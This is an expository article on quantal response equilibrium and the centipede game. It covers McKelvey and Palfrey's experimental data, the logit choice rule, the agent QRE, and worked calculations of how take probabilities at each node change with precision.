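# Quantal response equilibrium in sequential games and what it explains about the centipede game

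## The centipede game and how people play it

The centipede game is a two-player game in which the players take turns deciding whether to end the game and keep the larger share of a growing pot of money, or to pass the decision to the other player. Standard game theory predicts that the first player will end the game at once, leaving both players with very little. People in laboratories rarely play that way. Quantal response equilibrium, a theory that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) developed in the 1990s, is one attempt to explain why. Like standard game theory, it assumes that players correctly anticipate how others behave, but it doesn't assume that they always pick the best action. Instead, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, seldom make costly mistakes, and expect the same of everyone else. The centipede game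 has been one of the main tests of the theory.

### The rules and the payoffs

The version with the longest experimental record comes from *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992). It starts with two piles of money, one of 40 cents and one of 10 cents. The first mover can take or pass. Taking ends the game, and the first mover keeps the larger pile while the second mover gets the smaller. If the first mover passes, both piles double and the same choice goes to the second mover, who now gets the larger pile by taking. Each point at which a player must choose is a node. The short version has four nodes, with the first mover choosing at nodes 1 and 3 and the second mover at 2 and 4. If both players pass every time, the piles double once more and the first mover gets the larger one.

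The long version has six nodes and continues the same doubling, so taking at node 5 gives the players the same payoffs as four passes in the short version.

| How the game ends | First mover gets | Second mover gets |
|---|---|---|
| Take at node 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Take at node 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Take at node 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Take at node 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| All pass (four moves), or take at node 5 (six moves) | $6.40 | $1.60 |
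| Take at node 6 (six moves) | $3.20 | $12.80 |
| All pass (six moves) | $25.60 | $6.40 |

Other payoffs would also work if they keep the two properties that *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) uses to define the game. First, a player gets more by taking at a later turn than by taking now, which is a reason to pass. Second, a player who passes gets less than by taking now if the opponent takes next, which is a reason to take now. In the 1992 game, a player who passes can take four times as much if they get another turn, but ends up with half as much if the opponent takes first.

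The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the game in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981), using a tree with ten nodes and payoffs that grew by steady steps instead of doubling. The name comes from a version with a hundred nodes that Ken Binmore designed in 1987. The doubling payoffs come from a shorter game that Nimrod Megiddo and Robert Aumann studied in the 1980s.

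### Why theory says to take at once

The prediction comes from backward induction, which solves a game from its last node to its first. In the four-move game, it works as follows.

At node 4 the second mover can take $3.20 or pass and receive $1.60. Nobody moves afterwards, so a player who wants more money takes. At node 3 the first mover can take $1.60 or pass and receive $0.80 when the second mover takes at node 4, so the first mover takes. At node 2 the second mover can take $0.80 or pass and receive $0.40 when the first mover takes at node 3, so the second mover takes. At node 1 the first mover can take $0.40 or pass and receive $0.20 when the second mover takes at node 2, so the first mover takes. The game ends immediately and pays out $0.50 in total, although four passes would have paid out $8.00.

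Taking at the last node makes taking best at the node before, and so on back to the start, a process economists call unravelling. It leads to a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that are best responses to each other from every node onward, including nodes that play never reaches. In both games, the only such equilibrium is for the players to take at every node.

Every Nash equilibrium of the game also ends at node 1, even though Nash equilibrium is a looser requirement. It requires only that neither player could gain by switching to another strategy while the other player's stays fixed, and it does not restrict plans for nodes that play never reaches. Suppose that in some equilibrium play sometimes got past node 1, and consider the latest point at which the game could end. If that point comes after a pass at every node, the second mover is giving up half the available payoff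 at the last node and would gain by taking. If it is a take at some later node, the player who moved just before passed even though the other player was certain to take next, and would have doubled their own payoff by taking first. Someone gains by switching in either case, so no such equilibrium exists.

The argument relies on strong assumptions about the players. At node 4, the second mover only has to prefer $3.20 to $1.60. At node 3, the first mover must be sure that the second mover has this preference. At node 2, the second mover must be sure that the first mover is sure of it. Node 1 adds another layer, and the six-move game adds two more. According to Iriberri and colleagues, Aumann showed that common knowledge of rationality implies the equilibrium, but rationality alone does not. Common knowledge of rationality means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that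 everyone knows it, and so on without limit.

Rosenthal introduced the game to challenge this chain of certainties. He thought a player should assign a probability to each of the opponent's later moves and work backward with those probabilities. He illustrated this with a rule under which a player picks the better of two actions with probability 0.5 + 0.4*D*, up to a maximum of 1, where *D* is the difference in payoff between them. At the last of his ten nodes, the second mover gains 1 unit by taking, and so takes with probability 0.9. One node earlier, the first mover gets 8 from taking and expects 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3 from passing. Taking is still better, but only by 0.7, so the probability of taking falls to 0.78. One node before that, the second mover gets 9 from taking and expects about 8.64 from passing, which lowers the probability to about 0.64. Further back, passing becomes the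 better action, and its probability reaches 1 before the calculation gets to node 1.

A small doubt about the last move thus compounds until it overturns the prediction about the first. Rosenthal admitted that his rule was hard to believe, as was the assumption that both players know it, and he declined to offer a general method for deriving the probabilities. But he claimed that the same compounding would appear under any rule in which the chance of an error depends strongly enough on the payoff lost by making it. In 1981 he had no experimental data to compare with the argument.

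### The 1992 experiment

McKelvey and Palfrey collected the data from undergraduates at Caltech and Pasadena City College, who played over a network of computers in a Caltech laboratory. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes the procedure. Each subject became a first or second mover at the start of a session and kept that role throughout. Each first mover met each second mover exactly once, so nobody could use what they had learned about a particular opponent, or pass in the hope that the same person would return the favour in the next game. Nobody took part in more than one session, and everyone collected their winnings in cash at the end.

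There were seven sessions: three with four moves, three with six, and one with four moves and quadrupled payoffs. Sessions had 20 subjects, who played ten games each, or 18 subjects, who played nine. That makes 662 games. (The magazine gives the number of subjects as 138, but five sessions of 20 and two of 18 come to 136.)

Iriberri and colleagues found that 37 of those 662 games ended at the first node, where the theory predicts all of them should end. The share was 7 percent in the four-move game and under 1 percent in the six-move game. It was 15 percent in the session with quadrupled payoffs, according to *The Centipede Game*, EconPort's teaching page on the experiment.

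The take probability at each node, which is the share of players who took among those who had to choose there, gives a fuller record of play. The figures below come from *Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2015), with one correction.

| Node | Who chooses | Four moves: decisions | Four moves: take probability | Six moves: decisions | Six moves: take probability |
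|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First mover | 281 | .071 | 281 | .007 |
| 2 | Second mover | 261 | .383 | 279 | .065 |
| 3 | First mover | 161 | .644 | 261 | .215 |
| 4 | Second mover | 57 | .754 | 205 | .527 |
| 5 | First mover | – | – | 97 | .732 |
| 6 | Second mover | – | – | 26 | .846 |

The correction is to the take rate at node 5. The erratum prints .527, the same figure as at node 4, which cannot be right because the same table has 97 pairs reaching node 5 and only 26 reaching node 6. So 71 first movers must have taken at node 5, a rate of .732.

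A theory of play in this game therefore has to explain why taking is rare at the start and why it becomes steadily more likely as the game goes on. Backward induction explains neither, since it predicts a take probability of 1 at every move. A theory that people simply cooperate fits the data little better, since only 14 of the 281 four-move games and 4 of the 281 six-move games ran to the end without a take.

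The take probability rises within each role over the four-move game, from .071 to .644 for first movers and from .383 to .754 for second movers. This suggests that players changed their behaviour as the game went on, because selection alone would make the probability fall. A first mover who reaches node 3 has already passed once, so if some people were takers by temperament and others passers, the takers would drop out early and leave mostly passers at later nodes. Very few subjects behaved the same way at every turn. According to the magazine, one took at every opportunity and nine always passed.

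Players' decisions to take seem to depend more on how close the game is to its end than on how much money is at stake. Taking at node 3 gives the first mover $1.60 in both games, yet 64.4 percent took in the four-move game and 21.5 percent in the six-move game. The rates are much closer when nodes are counted back from the end. At the last node, they are 75.4 percent in the four-move game and 84.6 percent in the six-move game. At the node before, they are 64.4 and 73.2 percent, then 38.3 and 52.7, then 7.1 and 21.5. The six-move rate is somewhat higher at each step, so distance to the end doesn't fully explain the rates. The last four nodes of the six-move game are the four-move game with every payoff multiplied by four, and the players who reach them have already seen two passes.

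All these figures pool the games of a whole session, and subjects may have changed their play as they gained experience. *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games* (Kawagoe and Takizawa, 2010) reports that nobody took at node 1 in the first round of either game. In that round, the most common ending was a take at node 3 in the four-move game and at node 5 in the six-move game. The lack of takes at node 1 is weak evidence that play changed later, since there were only 29 first-round games of each length. If the true rate of taking at node 1 were 7 percent throughout, there would still be about a one in eight chance of seeing no such takes in 29 games.

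Accounts of the later rounds differ. The magazine describes games ending sooner as the session went on, with players who had lost out starting to take earlier. Nagel and Tang (1998), in *Experimental Results on the Centipede Game in Normal Form*, plotted the average ending node of the six-move games session by session and found no clear movement toward the equilibrium. Nagel and Tang suggest that McKelvey and Palfrey saw convergence because they had pooled the sessions. A replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), found somewhat faster unravelling over ten rounds. Any shift toward taking at once among the original subjects over their ten rounds was slight, and the pooled figures fairly describe how they played.

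### Passing early paid

Backward induction identifies the best action against an opponent who will take at the next node. Early in these games most opponents passed instead, so players who passed at the early nodes were not failing to work out what was good for them.

Consider a first mover in the four-move game who plans to pass at node 1 and take at node 3. With probability .383 the second mover takes at node 2 and the first mover gets $0.20. Otherwise the first mover reaches node 3 and takes $1.60. The plan is worth

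.383 × $0.20 + .617 × $1.60 ≈ $1.06,

against $0.40 for taking at once. Passing at both nodes was better still, at about $1.42, because a quarter of second movers passed at node 4 and handed the first mover $6.40. The second mover was in a similar position. Taking at node 2 gave $0.80, while passing there and taking at node 4 was worth .644 × $0.40 + .356 × $3.20, or about $1.40. Anyone who had studied the theory and followed it as a first mover would have earned 40 cents a game. The first movers in the experiment averaged about $1.13, and the second movers, to whom the equilibrium allots a dime, about $1.01.

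The doubling payoffs make it possible to say exactly how likely a take at the next node has to be before passing stops paying. A player who passes gets half the current payoff if the opponent takes next, and can count on four times the current payoff if the opponent passes. With *p* as the probability that the opponent takes next, passing is better whenever

½*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 1,

that is, whenever *p* is below 6/7, or about .857. The same threshold applies at every node except the last, where passing simply halves the payoff. Not one take probability in the table reaches it. Against the average opponent, then, the most profitable course in both games was to pass at every node but the last and to take there. The case is thin at node 5 of the six-move game, since it rests on the 26 decisions at node 6: 22 second movers took, and a single additional take would have tipped the balance the other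 way. At the early nodes it is not close at all.

Iriberri and colleagues make the same point about the opening moves, that even a selfish and fully rational player should pass if the opponent is unlikely to take next. The rarity of taking at node 1 is therefore not evidence that first movers are generous or confused, though it may depend on someone later in the game being so, or on first movers believing that someone is. McKelvey and Palfrey gave this kind of explanation in 1992, arguing that a small chance of facing an altruist who always passes is enough to make selfish players pass early too.

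Choices in the middle of the game are harder to explain as good play. At node 3 of the four-move game, 64 percent of first movers took $1.60, when passing would have earned them about $2.18 on average. They had little chance to learn this, because only 57 games reached node 4, and a first mover typically had about two chances in a session to see what a second mover does there. A first mover who expected the second mover to take at least six times in seven was right to take at node 3. The frequencies alone cannot show whether those takes were mistakes or sensible choices based on a wrong belief.

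## Noisy best response as an equilibrium, from one-shot to sequential games

A theory that allows for error has to cover both the errors people make and their beliefs about each other's errors. In quantal response equilibrium, both come from a single rule that turns expected payoffs into choice probabilities.

### From payoffs to probabilities

A quantal response function takes the expected payoff of each available action and returns the probability that a player chooses it. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) require that every action has some probability, that a better action has a higher probability than a worse one, that an action's probability rises with its own payoff, and that probabilities change continuously with payoffs. Exact best response violates the first and last conditions, because it gives inferior actions zero probability and an action's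 probability jumps from 0 to 1 when it becomes the best. Rosenthal's linear rule from 1981 comes closer, but it also gives the worse action zero probability once the payoff difference is large enough.

The idea came from psychology. Experimenters asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. The answers were reliable when the difference was large and close to random when it was small. Duncan Luce's 1959 model sets the probability of choosing an option equal to its intensity divided by the sum of all the intensities. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that this rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and that adding the same amount to every payoff changes the probabilities. A player choosing between $3 and $1 would pick the $3 three times in four, but adding $10 to both payoffs would lower the probability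 of the better choice to 13 in 24.

The logit rule avoids both problems by using exponentials:

*P*(*a*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*b*)).

Here *U*(*a*) is the expected payoff of action *a*, and the sum runs over all available actions *b*. The number β, which most papers write as λ, is the precision of the player's choices.

The formula follows from two assumptions. First, a random disturbance ε shifts how each payoff looks to the player at the moment of choice, and the player picks the action with the largest value of *U*(*a*) + ε/β, which can vary from one occasion to the next. Second, the disturbances are independent and all follow the extreme value distribution, in which the chance of a value below *x* is exp(−exp(−*x*)).

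With two actions, the first of them better by *D*, the player chooses the first whenever ε₂ is less than ε₁ + β*D*. If ε₁ happens to equal *x*, the chance of that is exp(−exp(−*x* − β*D*)). Averaging over all values of *x*, and writing *s* for exp(−*x*), gives

∫ exp(−*s*(1 + exp(−β*D*))) d*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β*D*)),

with *s* running from 0 to infinity. This is the logit formula for two actions. With more actions the same calculation adds one exponential term for each. Normally distributed disturbances would give a slightly different curve, which statisticians call probit.

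With two actions, the choice probabilities depend only on the payoff difference multiplied by β. The table shows the probability of choosing the better action.

| Precision β (per dollar) | Better by $0.20 | Better by $1 | Better by $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .500 | .500 | .500 |
| 0.5 | .525 | .622 | .924 |
| 1 | .550 | .731 | .993 |
| 3 | .646 | .953 | over .999 |
| 10 | .881 | over .999 | over .999 |

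At β = 0, payoffs have no influence, and a player with *n* actions chooses each with probability 1/*n*. As β goes to infinity, the probability of the best action goes to 1. A player with a precision (β) of 1 per dollar chooses almost at random when 20 cents are at stake and almost never errs when $5 are. The value of β depends on the unit of money, so 1 per dollar becomes 0.01 when payoffs are measured in cents.

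The disturbances could stand for mistakes, lapses of attention, or a passing wish to be generous that the experimenter can't observe. McKelvey and Palfrey showed in *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1996) that their equilibrium is equivalent to one in which players choose without error but have privately known disturbances to their payoffs. An experimenter therefore can't distinguish an error from an unobserved taste of this kind using data on choices alone. The assumption that the disturbances are independent and identically distributed across actions matters because, without restrictions of that sort, the theory can fit any behaviour in a one-shot game, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2007).

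### Players who expect each other's mistakes

In a game, an action's expected payoff depends on how the other players choose, and their choices are noisy too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined an equilibrium that accounts for this in games where everyone moves at once. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of choice probabilities in which each player's probabilities are a noisy response to the expected payoffs implied by the other players' probabilities.

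Goeree and colleagues illustrate this in their 2018 primer with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. A lone defector gets 12 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 7*p* and defecting is worth 4 + 8*p*, so defecting is better by 4 + *p*. With β = 0.4, the equilibrium *p* has to satisfy

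*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(0.4(4 + *p*))).

Starting from a guess of .5, the right-hand side is .142. Putting .142 back in gives .160, the next round gives .159, and the value then stays there. Each player cooperates about 16 percent of the time and correctly expects the other to do the same. With β = 4 the cooperation rate is practically zero, and it cannot exceed one half at any precision because defecting is always the better action.

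An equilibrium exists in this example because the right-hand side changes continuously from .168 to .119 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. It starts above *p* and ends below it, so the two must be equal somewhere in between. The general proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees such a point for any continuous rule that turns one set of choice probabilities into another. Exact best responses jump from 0 to 1 and can skip the point where the two sides would be equal. In a Nash equilibrium, indifferent players can mix their actions in whatever proportion makes the two sides equal.

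Mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium has an odd implication in a lopsided version of matching pennies that Jack Ochs tested. Player 1 wins if the two players choose the same action, and wins four times as much for matching on the first action as for matching on the second. Player 2 wins if they differ. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses each action half the time, however large the bigger prize, because player 1's mix has to keep player 2 indifferent between the two actions. Ochs's subjects playing as player 1 chose the first action 52.7 percent of the time in the first sixteen rounds, and that share later rose to 57.3 percent and then 61.0 percent.

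In a QRE, a bigger prize attracts more choices. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, recomputed the best-fitting equilibrium for each block of rounds. The predicted rate was between 61 and 62 percent in all three, which is too high for the opening rounds and about right for the later ones. In a last block of only four rounds, the rate fell to 45.5 percent, and the best-fitting QRE was the Nash equilibrium.

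In both games the noise changes behaviour modestly, but in other games its effects can compound. Goeree and colleagues describe an experiment in which two sellers each pick a price between 60 and 160. The seller with the lower price sells one unit, while the other has to match that price and sells only a fraction of a unit. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is a price of 60, whatever the fraction. Prices averaged just under 70 when the fraction was 0.2 and 121 when it was 0.8.

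With a fraction of 0.8, the seller with the higher price loses little. Some sellers will therefore price high by mistake, which makes it worthwhile for others to raise their prices too. A high price then loses a seller even less. The QRE averages are 78 and 128, which the researchers calculated using a precision they had estimated from an earlier experiment on a different game. So a small amount of noise can move an equilibrium across most of the range of possible prices. Rosenthal's argument about the centipede game had the same structure.

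### Other ways to allow for error

In 1975, before QRE, Reinhard Selten modeled mistakes as "trembles", which give every action a small probability of being played by accident. He then let that probability shrink to zero and kept only the equilibria that remained in the limit. QRE keeps the errors because they are part of what the theory has to explain.

With uniform trembles, a player also errs equally often whether the error costs a little money or a lot. A player who chooses at random 10 percent of the time and otherwise best responds will pick the better of two actions 95 percent of the time, however small its advantage. In the centipede game, the probability of taking at each node would therefore be either .95 or .05, unless the player was exactly indifferent. The observed rates instead rise gradually as the game proceeds. McKelvey and Palfrey's own 1992 analysis used errors unrelated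 to payoffs, and it also had to assume that some players were altruists.

An ε-equilibrium instead limits the cost of errors by allowing any behaviour in which no player could gain more than a fixed amount ε by switching strategy. If ε is 20 cents in the four-move game and both players plan to take at every node after the first, passing at node 1 costs the first mover exactly 20 cents, so any probability of taking at that node is allowed. The concept therefore leaves open which errors players make and how often. A logit QRE assigns a positive probability to every error, and expensive errors are rare.

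The closest alternative to QRE is noisy Nash play, in which players make errors but expect others not to. McKelvey and Palfrey used a model of this kind as a benchmark for their own. With some probability a player follows the Nash strategy, which ignores everyone's randomness, and otherwise the player chooses at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, expecting an opponent who never errs would raise a player's probability of cooperating only slightly, from .159 to .168.

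In a QRE, each player's expected payoffs include the effect of the other player's errors, which matters a great deal in the centipede game. Against opponents who never err, taking is the better action at every node, so adding noise to the Nash prediction can lower the probability of taking from 1 to .5 but no further. First movers took far less often than that at node 1. For the probability to fall below .5, passing must be the better action, and at node 1 it is better only if the second mover might pass too, which QRE allows.

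### One noisy choice at a time

A player in a sequential game may have to choose more than once. McKelvey and Palfrey extended their theory to such games in 1998 by treating each decision point as if a separate agent controlled it. A player's agents all share that player's payoffs, but each has its own disturbances, which arise only when play reaches its decision point. An agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE) is a set of choice probabilities, one for each action at each decision point, in which every agent responds noisily to continuation values. The continuation value of an action is the player's expected payoff from choosing it, given the noisy choices of all later agents.

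When players can see all earlier moves, as in the centipede game, the solution comes from working backwards. Let *T* be the payoff from taking at some node and *C* the continuation value of passing there, both for the player who has to choose. The take probability is

*t* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*T* − *C*))).

At the last node, *C* is the amount the player gets when the game ends with a pass, so the formula gives *t* directly. That probability determines the value of passing at the node before, which gives the take probability there, and so on back to node 1. Each step has one solution, so there is exactly one AQRE for each β. Rosenthal's 1981 calculation followed the same steps with a straight line in place of the logit curve. One-shot games are harder to solve because all the probabilities depend on each other. Turocy put the practical limit for estimating a QRE at about 100 strategies in total.

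In the definition, "everyone who moves later" includes the player's own later agents. Suppose one person can stop and receive $1.00, or continue to a second choice between $1.20 and nothing. Someone who never errs continues. With β = 1, the person picks the $1.20 at the second choice with probability .769, so continuing is worth only about $0.92 and stopping is better. With β = 2, a later slip is unlikely enough that continuing is worth $1.10 and is better again. First movers in the centipede game face the same problem at node 1, because the value of passing depends partly on what they will do at node 3.

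The earlier agent considers only the monetary payoffs, so a disturbance that makes the worse action look attractive at the second choice does not raise the value of continuing at the first. This is one reason the number and order of choices can matter in AQRE even when the possible outcomes stay the same. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists AQRE among several behavioural theories that can make different predictions for games that standard theory treats as equivalent.

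In an AQRE, every action has positive probability, so play reaches every node with positive probability. This removes a long-standing difficulty in games where players can't see everything that has happened. A player who moves without knowing exactly where they are in the game needs beliefs about how play got there, and Bayes' rule derives those beliefs from the other players' strategies. If those strategies gave that point no chance of arising, the rule would require dividing by zero, and the theorist would have to choose the beliefs some other way.

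As β grows, the probability of suboptimal actions goes to zero and AQRE approaches a sequential equilibrium, a refinement of subgame perfect equilibrium for games with hidden information. Sequential equilibrium requires each player to act optimally at every decision point, given beliefs that are the limit of those obtained by Bayes' rule when every action has positive probability. An AQRE with a very large β nearly meets both conditions, because its beliefs already follow from Bayes' rule and almost all its choices are best responses. The standard prediction is the only sequential equilibrium of the centipede game, so AQRE comes close to that prediction when β is high and can explain why people pass only at lower values of β.

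### Following the path from random play

Precision can also help to choose among equilibria when a game has several. At β = 0, the only QRE has everyone choosing at random. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, a single path of QRE leads from that point to one particular Nash equilibrium as β goes to infinity. In 1998 they extended this result to sequential equilibria. Turocy calls this path the principal branch.

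A game with a safe and a risky action shows how the path settles on one equilibrium. The safe action always yields 4, and the risky one yields 5 if the other player also chooses it and 0 otherwise. Both players choosing the risky action is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing the safe one. If the other player chooses the risky action with probability *p*, its expected payoff exceeds that of the safe action by 5*p* − 4.

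Against a random opponent, the risky action is therefore worse than the safe one by 1.5. As soon as β rises above zero, both players choose the risky action less than half the time, which makes it even less attractive. The path can never return to *p* = .5, because a player who expected the other to take the risk half the time would take it less often than that. The path ends with both players choosing the safe action.

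Two more equilibria appear once β passes about 3.9, both with *p* above .9. Neither is connected to the path, so the selection rule does not select them, even though players earn more in them. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* shows in general which Nash equilibrium the path selects in two-player, two-action coordination games.

Extra equilibria like these also affect computation. Repeatedly feeding probabilities back into the formula worked for the prisoner's dilemma, but in other games this can reach an equilibrium off the path or never settle. Turocy therefore recommends following the path, starting from random play.

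The selection rule is most useful in signalling games, where one player has private information and another must infer it from that player's actions. Suppose a sender is equally likely to be type A or type B and can stay out or enter. Either type gets 5 by staying out. If the sender enters, a receiver who doesn't know the type chooses a friendly or hostile response. Type A gets 4 from entering in either case, while type B gets 7 if the response is friendly and 0 if it is hostile. The receiver gets 1 for being friendly to B or hostile to A, and 0 otherwise.

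In one sequential equilibrium, B enters, A stays out, and the receiver is friendly. In another, nobody enters, because the receiver would take any entrant for an A and be hostile. That belief is consistent with Bayes' rule because nobody enters, but a refinement called the intuitive criterion rules it out. Type A can never gain by entering, so the receiver should conclude that an entrant is a B and be friendly, and B would then want to enter.

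The path from random play nevertheless leads to the equilibrium in which nobody enters. Against a receiver who responds at random, entering lowers A's expected payoff by 1 unit and B's by 1.5, so B enters by mistake less often than A. An entrant is then more likely to be an A, so the receiver becomes more likely to respond with hostility, and B loses even more by entering. At β = 1, A enters 27 percent of the time and B 8 percent, and the receiver is friendly 37 percent of the time. All three figures go to zero as β grows. The intuitive criterion depends on which type could conceivably gain from entering, while the receiver's beliefs in an AQRE depend on which type loses less by entering, given how the receiver actually responds.

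McKelvey and Palfrey tested the rule in 1998 on data from two sets of signalling experiments. For one set, reported in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, Banks, Camerer and Porter designed a series of games to compare increasingly strict refinements. Their subjects tended to play the more refined equilibrium, up to a refinement called divinity. Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt ran the other set. The logit selection predicted patterns of play in these data, even where it conflicted with the intuitive criterion. The selected equilibrium depends only on the game's payoffs, so McKelvey and Palfrey had no parameter to adjust in making the selection. But both sets of results were already in print when they applied the rule, which makes this weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

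## What the theory predicts at each node as precision rises

The centipede game has exactly one AQRE for each value of the precision parameter β, so solving it at different values gives a single path from random play to taking at every node. Starting from random play, greater precision at first makes players pass more often at the early nodes, and it leads them to take there only when β is high.

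### Four moves at a precision of 1.70

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, applied the theory to their own experiment. A convenient example is β = 1.70 per dollar, the value that best fits their four-move data.

At node 4 the second mover gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing. The difference is $1.60, so the take probability is

*t*₄ = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.70 × 1.60)) = .938.

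The second mover therefore passes at node 4 about 6 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues point out that the full $1.60 affects this choice even if few games get this far, because in an AQRE the agent at node 4 chooses only once play reaches that node.

At node 3 the first mover can take $1.60. Passing yields $0.80 if the second mover takes and $6.40 if the second mover passes, so its continuation value is

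.938 × $0.80 + .062 × $6.40 ≈ $1.15.

At node 3, taking is better than passing by 45 cents, which gives *t*₃ = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.70 × 0.454)) = .684. The 6 percent chance that the second mover passes at node 4, giving the first mover $6.40 instead of $0.80, adds about 35 cents to the value of passing. If the second mover never passed at node 4, the take probability at node 3 would be .796.

At node 2 the second mover can take $0.80. After a pass, the first mover takes at node 3 with probability .684, leaving the second mover with $0.40. Otherwise play reaches node 4, which is worth .938 × $3.20 + .062 × $1.60, or about $3.10, to the second mover. The continuation value of passing is

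.684 × $0.40 + .316 × $3.10 ≈ $1.25.

Passing is now the better action. By coincidence the advantage is again 45 cents, this time in the other direction, so *t*₂ = .316.

At node 1 the first mover can take $0.40. Reaching node 3 is worth .684 × $1.60 + .316 × $1.15, or about $1.46, so the continuation value of passing is

.316 × $0.20 + .684 × $1.46 ≈ $1.06.

At the first node, passing is better by 66 cents, so the probability of taking is *t*₁ = .246. The figures in McKelvey and Palfrey's erratum, from the last node to the first, are .938, .683, .315 and .246. The differences of .001 come from rounding β to 1.70.

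With these probabilities, about 25 percent of games end at node 1, 24 percent at node 2, 35 percent at node 3 and 15 percent at node 4. In the remaining 1 percent, both players pass every time. Most games end at node 2 or 3, even though both players care only about money and have correct expectations about each other.

The passes at node 4 only partly explain this. Without them, the take probabilities at nodes 1 to 3 would be .297, .427 and .796, so passing would still be the better action at the first two nodes. The first mover would pass at node 3 about 20 percent of the time, and the second mover prefers passing at node 2 whenever the chance of that is above one in seven. The effects of mistakes compound towards the start of the game, as they did in Rosenthal's calculation.

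### Raising the precision

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β. The last column shows how much more the first mover expects from passing than from taking at node 1.

| β (per dollar) | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Gain from passing at node 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .500 | .500 | .500 | .500 | $1.00 |
| 0.5 | .374 | .376 | .385 | .690 | $1.03 |
| 1 | .296 | .278 | .465 | .832 | $0.87 |
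| 1.7 | .246 | .316 | .684 | .938 | $0.66 |
| 2 | .236 | .376 | .762 | .961 | $0.59 |
| 3 | .271 | .602 | .906 | .992 | $0.33 |
| 5 | .493 | .851 | .982 | over .999 | $0.01 |
| 10 | .851 | .982 | over .999 | over .999 | −$0.17 |

Node 4 is the only node where the take probability always rises with β. Passing there costs the second mover $1.60 whatever anyone else does, so a more precise player makes that mistake less often. At the other nodes, the take probability first falls and then rises. The minimum is at a β of about 0.5 for node 3, 1.2 for node 2, and 2.1 for node 1.

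Goeree and colleagues attribute the initial fall to noise in later play. When β is close to zero, opponents pass about half the time, so passing is much better than taking at each of the first three nodes. Players who respond at all to payoffs therefore pass more often than they would at random. As β rises further, opponents take more reliably at the later nodes, and the advantage of passing shrinks and eventually becomes a loss. From then on, greater precision makes players more likely to take. Kawagoe and Takizawa noticed similar reversals in the predictions for a game in which the pot never grows, from Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of Constant-sum Centipede Games* (1996). The reversals, which they called a "strange property" of the model, follow from the assumption that players respond to each other's actual mistakes.

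As precision rises, the game thus lasts longer at first and then ends sooner. Players who choose at random make 0.94 passes per game on average. The average rises to 1.53 when β is about 1.1, then falls to 0.15 when β is 10. Their joint earnings rise from $1.50 per game under random play to $2.09 when β is 1, then fall to $0.58 when β is 10. Both players earn more when both are moderately prone to error than when both rarely err.

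Even if practice makes subjects more precise, the theory doesn't necessarily predict that they will take earlier as a session goes on. A group whose β rose from 1 to 2 would take less often at node 1 and more often at nodes 2, 3 and 4.

### How unravelling works its way back

Backward induction works from the last node to the first in a single chain of reasoning. In an AQRE, taking becomes the more likely action in that same order as β rises, with each node switching at its own value of β.

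At node 3 this happens when the second mover's take probability at node 4 passes 6/7, the level above which passing no longer pays. The take probability at node 4 equals 6/7 when exp(1.60β) = 6, so the threshold is

β = ln 6 / 1.60 ≈ 1.12.

The thresholds for the earlier nodes have no such simple formula, but solving the recursion numerically gives about 2.53 for node 2 and 5.06 for node 1. At each threshold, the probability of taking at the next node is about .856, slightly below 6/7 because a player who passes might not take at their next turn.

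When β is 1.70, taking is more likely than passing at nodes 3 and 4 but not at nodes 1 and 2. When β is 3, passing is still more likely only at node 1. The probability of taking depends on a player's position in the game, even though all players have the same precision and understanding of the rules.

The threshold roughly doubles each time unravelling moves back a node, because each node has half the money at stake of the node after it. Goeree and colleagues note that doubling every payoff in a logit model has the same effect as doubling β, so a player with half as much at stake needs twice the precision to choose the better move just as reliably.

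Once taking at node 4 is practically certain, node 3 is effectively the last node. The first mover there chooses between $1.60 and $0.80, half the $3.20 and $1.60 that the second mover chooses between at node 4. Doubling β then shifts every take probability back by one node. In the table's last two rows, the probabilities at nodes 2 and 3 when β is 5 reappear at nodes 1 and 2 when β is 10.

Unravelling is therefore slowest where the least money is at stake. A first mover who passes at node 1 is only 20 cents worse off if the second mover takes the pot at node 2. Even at a β of 10, when the second mover almost never errs at node 4, the first mover still has a 15 percent chance of passing at node 1.

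### The lowest possible rate of taking at the first node

Across all values of β, the lowest probability of taking at the first node of this game is .235 (node 1 column).

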